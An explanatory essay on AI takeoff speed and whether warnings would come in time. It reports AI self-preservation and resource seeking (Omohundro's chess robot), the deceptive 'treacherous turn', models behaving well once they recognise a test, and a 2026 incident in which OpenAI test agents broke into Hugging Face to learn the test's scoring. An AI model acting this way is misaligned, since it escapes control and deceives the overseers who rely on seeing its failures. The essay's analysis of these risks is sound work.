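Goertzel supplies only the first step, and even that is partly an inference from his dates and from the invitation he wrote with his son. He comes close to the second step when he expects programmers to build agents that act independently. Other people make the claims about visible failures and timely correction. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in their survey of proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, note that AGI is easier to control when people have more time to adapt to it. Slow progress might also let engineers work out machine ethics piece by piece, without first settling on a complete theory of human values.

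The argument held for computer-based trading, one of Goertzel's six areas. On 6 May 2010 automated trading contributed to a "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in under an hour. Five weeks later the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved rules that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Everyone could see the failure and one regulator had the power to act on it, but both conditions might be missing for general AI.

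### The case for a fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability. A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a gradual one years or decades. The economist Hanson and Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated takeoff at length in 2008. Hanson expected many AI projects to advance together by sharing and trading improvements, while Yudkowsky thought one project could get far ahead of all the others.

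At the conference where Goertzel's paper originated, Omohundro gave a reason to doubt that early systems would reveal the danger of later ones. His *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012) describes a chess robot that tries to protect itself and acquire resources, although nobody has programmed it to, because it can't win games when switched off and wins more of them with more computing power. Müller quotes Omohundro's conclusion that the goal of winning at chess motivates "breaking into computers and robbing banks".

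These crimes are useful to the robot only if it can get away with them. A weak version would just play chess, so its good record would not show how a stronger one would behave. A more capable system might also behave well deliberately until it was strong enough to stop doing so, a possibility Bostrom called the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Omohundro still thought that developing AI in stages could help, as long as developers planned the stages. His "Safe-AI Scaffolding" strategy would keep early systems in tightly restricted environments and use them to design less restricted successors, with mathematical proofs of safety where possible.

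In his chapter of the 2016 book, which CRC Press lists as *Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff*, Daniel Dewey supposes that each advanced AI project carries some risk of a catastrophic fast takeoff, so humanity's chance of survival shrinks exponentially as projects accumulate. If the risk were 2 per cent per project, the chance of getting through 50 projects would be 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. Even after 49 safe projects, the fiftieth would be as dangerous as the first. Dewey therefore looks for ways to end the risk altogether, such as international coordination, rather than relying on learning from accidents.

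Sotala and Yampolskiy use "hard takeoff" for a rise to effective control of the world within a few years or less, because even a few years might be too short for society to react. They describe three ways it could happen, each with its own conditions:

- **Hardware overhang.** Computing power gets ahead of software, so that when someone finally writes the software for AGI, there are already enough cheap machines to run thousands or millions of copies.
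- **Speed explosion.** AI designs faster hardware, runs on it and designs the next generation sooner. This requires automating much of hardware manufacturing, since people would otherwise set the pace.
- **Intelligence explosion.** AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still. This requires large improvements that remain to be found and that make further improvement easier.

They also warn that a takeoff could be soft for ten years, giving "a false sense of security", and then turn hard. One way this could happen follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose AI does its share of research instantly, so that only the human share takes time. Then

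speed-up = 1 ÷ human share

Halving the human share of research doubles its speed, which may not look alarming. Cutting the share to 10 per cent makes research ten times as fast, and cutting it to 1 per cent makes it a hundred times as fast. Automation could therefore proceed at an even pace while most of the acceleration came near the end. (Sotala and Yampolskiy say that going from 50 per cent to 1 per cent makes development ninety-nine times faster, but that is the gain over fully human research. Research at 1 per cent is fifty times as fast as at 50 per cent.)

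The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expects a similar sequence. "A gradual, messy series of innovations" would blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. Many experts believe that machines past that line could improve themselves at an accelerating rate. On this view, gradual progress makes the warning harder to recognise because no single system clearly marks the change.

Sotala and Yampolskiy don't assume that a soft takeoff would be safe either. It could leave many AGIs spread through the economy, where competition might favour those least constrained by human values. People might also come to depend on AGIs too heavily to replace them, even after noticing a problem.

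### Would people recognise the warning?

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this question in "Will AGI surprise the world?", a post on the forum LessWrong. He was answering Yudkowsky, who doubted that better AI would persuade people to take safety seriously. Yudkowsky expected most people to see each breakthrough as another press release, like those about Deep Blue and Watson, and to keep their existing beliefs. Muehlhauser was more hopeful about policymakers and research funders, who he thought would begin to respond once prestigious scientists acknowledged that AGI might be only a few decades away. The two disagreed less about whether there would be signs than about whether people would act on them.

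Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that the signs would be very hard to miss. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the usual rate, so even his slow takeoff would be fast. His main reason was that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to transform the economy.

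Defenders of a fast takeoff often reply with the example of humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are fairly similar although only humans went to the moon. Christiano answered that evolution did not select apes for their ability to build technology, whereas AI developers directly pursue useful abilities and so are unlikely to miss such a large gain. In a 2021 discussion with him, Yudkowsky objected that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's effects on the economy small until very late. The evidence so far fits that objection, since world output was growing far more slowly than 19 per cent a year in 2026, although AI was by then speeding up research inside at least one leading company.

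In 2026, world output was growing by far less than 19 per cent a year, although AI was already speeding up research inside at least one leading company.

### How much time a warning gives

Even a warning that everyone recognises is useful only if it comes early enough. The time available is

warning time = (danger level − level at first sign) ÷ yearly rate of progress

Suppose that the first clear sign of a danger appears 28 points below the dangerous level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 28-point gap is invented, and nobody knows of an index score that marks danger. If scores rise 14 points a year, roughly the recent trend, the sign gives two years of warning. If they rise 28 points a year, it gives one. If companies and governments need 18 months to respond, they finish six months early at the slower rate and six months late at the faster one.

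The formula assumes a constant rate, which can mislead planners when progress is accelerating. If the rate starts at 14 points a year but doubles every year, AI covers the 28 points in about 15 months, and people who expected two years would finish their 18-month response three months late. Even at a steady 14 points a year, six months of arguing about whether the sign is real would use up the whole margin.

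### The July 2026 break-in

Specialists had some warning of the most prominent AI incident of 2026. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, covers March to June and describes an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

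In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents were involved, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

The incident resembles Omohundro's example, since agents with an ordinary goal broke into someone else's computers to help achieve it. It is weaker evidence for a general drive to acquire resources, because the agents were already working on hacking tasks. It also supports the argument for gradual progress in one respect, because the agents could do something alarming but could not hide it or keep people from stopping them. The failure was therefore visible while the damage was limited.

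Developers can't count on the next failure being as visible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its developers don't see the early failure they are looking for.

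### Faster progress at Anthropic

The second sign was a change in the rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

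METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

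In the invented example above, a response that takes 18 months arrives in time only if progress is slower than about 1.33 times the rate of 14 points a year. Almost all of METR's plausible range is above 1.33, although the comparison is rough because METR used a different baseline.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that speeding up progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers. Progress depends on both training compute and better software. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Better software depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, tripling the pace of software improvement without more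 compute takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

Cotra gives a range of four to nine times for the speed-up, then raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. By Sotala and Yampolskiy's arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up would mean people were doing at most a tenth of the original work, and each halving of what remained would double the speed again. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. It roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold speed-up, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

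That result had already led some people to dismiss earlier signs. In *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong, wunan pointed to reports by Anthropic's heaviest AI users that AI had at least doubled their output. Someone replied, "I basically just don't believe it", citing METR's experiment. Part of the difficulty is that this doubt was reasonable. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, so outsiders had weaker evidence.

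Anthropic had set a threshold for this situation. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

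The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so the threshold could not settle the disagreement. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, about three months after the August report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

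Outsiders still can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### The responses

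OpenAI responded within weeks. Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused again, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

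These are substantial changes, but the September incident came after the first pause, which suggests that the first response was incomplete. The pauses also applied to only one company. At 14 index points a year, an 11-day pause across the whole industry would delay progress by less than half a point, so its value depends almost entirely on what developers fix during it.

Legislators in New York and Illinois acted on concerns that predated the break-in, as Muehlhauser had hoped they would. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, probably too soon for the break-in to have shaped it. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027.

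The New York law requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the payments-industry publication The Paypers. That should make failures more visible. The law does less to encourage developers to slow down, since the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

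Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by about 21 points in that time, nearly the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody knows what level would be dangerous, so it is unclear whether the audits will start soon enough.
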